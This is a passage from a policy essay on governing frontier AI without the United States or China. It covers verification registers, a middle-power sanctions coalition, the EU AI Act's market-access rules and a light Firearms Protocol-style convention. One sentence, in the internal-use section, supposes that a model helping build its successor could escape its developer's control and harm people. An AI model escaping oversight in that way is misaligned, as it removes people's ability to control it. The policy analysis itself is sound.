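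One country could take some of MIRI's preparatory steps alone. Before any cap, MIRI wants the two governments to track AI hardware at home, pay for research on verification, tell each other about major training runs and promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. Either country could start a chip register now without the other. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that states can limit AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. One country could build the systems for this first and let the other inspect them later. This would shorten negotiations if the missing government later decided to join, but it would not stop a race.

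### A coalition that starts without either

Most countries cannot win an AI race. If they do nothing, they have to side with one of the leaders and hope that it avoids a catastrophe they cannot prevent themselves, and that it respects their independence after it wins. In 2025, researchers at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, published a plan for these middle powers to force the leaders into an agreement instead.

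Under the plan, the treaty would take effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, no member has to impose penalties, so a government can join early without facing the United States alone. Members would then ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The penalties would grow as a country crossed agreed lines in its research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence. Members would all act at the same time so that a penalised country could not retaliate against them one by one. The plan relies on a system like MIRI's for inspections.

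The population condition is hard to meet. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but only 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other large developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The EU and India alone could narrowly meet both conditions. But India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom have all signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they have recently agreed to help the United States protect a supply chain that the coalition would be asking them to use against it.

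In theory, the coalition's greatest leverage is its control of chip production. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined, they could stop selling lithography machines, logic dies and memory to the United States and China. No American company could quickly replace them. But the effect on training would be slow, because American developers would keep the chips they already had, and better methods would let them keep advancing for some time without new hardware.

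The same suppliers depend on the United States for their security, so they could not easily defy it, whatever their voters thought about superintelligence. Taiwan would also have trouble joining formally because it is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Without Taiwan and South Korea, the coalition would be left with control over ASML's machines and access to its members' markets. That could slow the construction of new chip factories but would do little to stop chips already on their way to data centres.

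Members could also ban American AI services. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would then lose a large part of their foreign revenue, and investors might lend them less for new data centres. But members' own businesses would immediately lose the best tools, while every country would benefit from a safer race. This is the same free-riding problem, and it is worse here because the United States could offer any single member a better deal for leaving. The plan's agreed schedule of penalties makes it harder for a member to hesitate, but it cannot force a government to stay.

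The earlier game shows roughly how large the penalties would have to be. With a harm of 20, a penalty of more than 20 on each racer would make restraint stable if both leaders had already chosen it. The penalty would have to exceed 40 to make restraint the better choice even when the rival raced. If a leader valued victory at 1,000 instead of 100, this second threshold would rise from 40 to 490. Penalties that worked while superintelligence seemed distant might therefore fail once leaders thought it was two years away, which is also when other countries would be most willing to impose them. Only a military threat would then remain, and few governments would believe one against a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

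The coalition would be far more powerful if either the United States or China joined. With the United States, it would control almost the whole chip supply, and China would face exclusion from most of the rich world's markets. With China, it would gain a huge market and most of the world's rare earths, although the United States would still have most of the computing power. The hope behind the plan is that each country would come to see membership as a way to isolate the other. China has joined two arms treaties that the United States had rejected, which shows that a rival's absence can make a treaty attractive. But this agreement would require China to halt its own frontier research, a far greater sacrifice than either arms treaty required.

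The coalition therefore has real leverage, but it is greatest early, before the leaders expect to win soon, and it depends on a few suppliers that have strong reasons to stay out. Middle powers could instead withhold approval for new data centres or buy AI services only from companies that accept outside tests. This smaller version would be easier to hold together and might still influence developers, but it would not bring about a halt.

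### Rules on what companies may sell

A government can set a market-access rule without the consent of the producer's government, so it avoids the problem of recruitment. Negotiators can also combine many such rules into an international system. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would inspect each country's regulation of civilian AI, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national air-safety authorities. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

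Certifying whole countries instead of testing individual products could cover dangerous models that developers never release, because a government would have to supervise training and internal use as well as sales to earn its certificate. The proposal excludes military AI.

The system would work poorly without the United States. Programmers and engineers around the world use American models, so a ban on everything those models helped to make could cover much of the world's software and many manufactured goods. Customs officers could not tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. The Montreal Protocol's parties gave up on a similar ban on goods made with CFCs for the same reason. Because Chinese AI companies earn much less abroad than American ones, the ban would be easier to apply if China were the only important country without a certificate, but it would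 also put less pressure on those companies.

The European Union already has a market-access rule for frontier AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Non-European developers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

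Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The law gets its force from the prospect of losing European customers, which would usually cost a developer more than the fine.

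The EU's AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, whether or not the United States joins any agreement. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, while their government was condemning global AI governance. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it when it sells in Europe. If a developer finds it cheaper to test one model properly than to maintain a separate version for Europe, customers elsewhere benefit too.

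The Act regulates training only indirectly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, they can learn this before the training run ends. The developer must also record how it trained the model. But the law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission cannot order a company in Texas to stop a training run, and it has little power over a company that has no plans to sell the model in Europe.

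Internal use is a larger gap. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats a model as outside the rules if its owner uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this covers a model used only to help build its successor, which is the use that most worries supporters of a slowdown. If such a model escaped its developer's control, it could harm people in Europe even if nobody there had ever bought access to it.

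Developers can also respond to a law by keeping their models out of the market it covers, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model protects Europeans from its ordinary mistakes but not from cyberattacks that foreign criminals launch with it. Open-weight models are hard to control even when the law clearly applies. The Commission can order a Chinese developer to withdraw one, and can stop European companies from offering it, but cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that gives its model away and has no European customers may also ignore a fine.

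If Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and Canada also adopted the EU's conditions, an American developer would find it harder to avoid them by leaving, because it would have to give up all of those markets. But governments have chosen very different forms of law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the twenty addressed the same four functions in similar terms but disagreed about almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model together with a numerical threshold. Most governments would therefore not agree on which of a company's models a common condition covers, so the company could hardly meet it.

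Together, these governments could still bar from their markets any model from a developer that did not let outside auditors examine its training and its internal use of unreleased systems. These audits would cover activities that a test of the finished product would miss. American and Chinese developers could accept them without a treaty, unless their own governments forbade it. But the rule would fail when it was most needed if a determined company decided that an internal lead in AI research was worth more than foreign sales.

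### A broad convention with light duties

A convention modelled closely on the Firearms Protocol would require much less of states. They would register companies that trained models above some size, require them to keep records of each training run, and make it an offence to hide a serious incident. They would also answer each other's questions about a model involved in an attack or accident, much as parties to the Protocol answer requests to trace a gun. Any forty or so states could bring the convention into force, governments would report on their own compliance, and non-parties would face no penalty. The Council of Europe's AI convention already requires nearly as little, though most of its duties concern the use of AI.

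An AI treaty could take effect without the United States and China, but it would cover few of the activities that matter. If every other country joined, the parties would have only about 18% of the world's AI computing power and would conduct almost none of its frontier training. Their share of computing power would rise to about 28% if China also joined, or to 90% if the United States joined instead.

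Still, the parties could do useful work on American and Chinese models used inside their own borders. If a Canadian hospital and a Japanese bank both reported that an American model had failed in the same way, investigators could find the common cause sooner than either country would alone, even if the United States did not take part. Parties could also agree on one form for incident reports and one way to count training compute. The twenty middle powers' rules cover similar subjects, which suggests that the parties would not have to start from nothing.

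Shared standards could make it easier for a leading country to join later. If American developers already kept the required records in order to sell in Europe and Asia, ratification would add little to their costs, and they might prefer one set of treaty requirements to a dozen national ones. A future American government could then join without fighting its own industry. But Britain and Japan stayed out of the Protocol even though joining would have cost them little, so the convention would also need to offer the leading countries benefits such as access to other parties' incident reports or automatic recognition of their safety tests.

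Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects the American rejection of global governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, but thinks those organisations may come to matter less. Both could happen if China joined a convention and the United States stayed out. Chinese officials would help write the standards, and some Americans would then see those standards as a rival's project, which would make it harder for a later president to accept them.

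Delay would be a more serious problem. If the convention took as long as the Protocol to enter into force, better methods could cut the compute needed for a given capability from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²³ in the meantime. Parties could update an outdated threshold by vote, but diplomats and technical experts would have spent those years on a treaty that did not restrain the leading developers. The lost time would matter less if they could not have reached a stronger agreement anyway, which seems likely while the United States rejects one.

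False assurance is harder to measure. A minister who could point to an AI treaty with a hundred members might face less pressure to fund defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, even if the treaty did not affect the developers most likely to cause them. Buyers might also assume that a registered model was safe, although registration would show only that its maker had filed the papers. The parties could limit this danger by publishing an annual figure for the share of frontier training that the convention covered, which would at first be close to zero without the United States and China.
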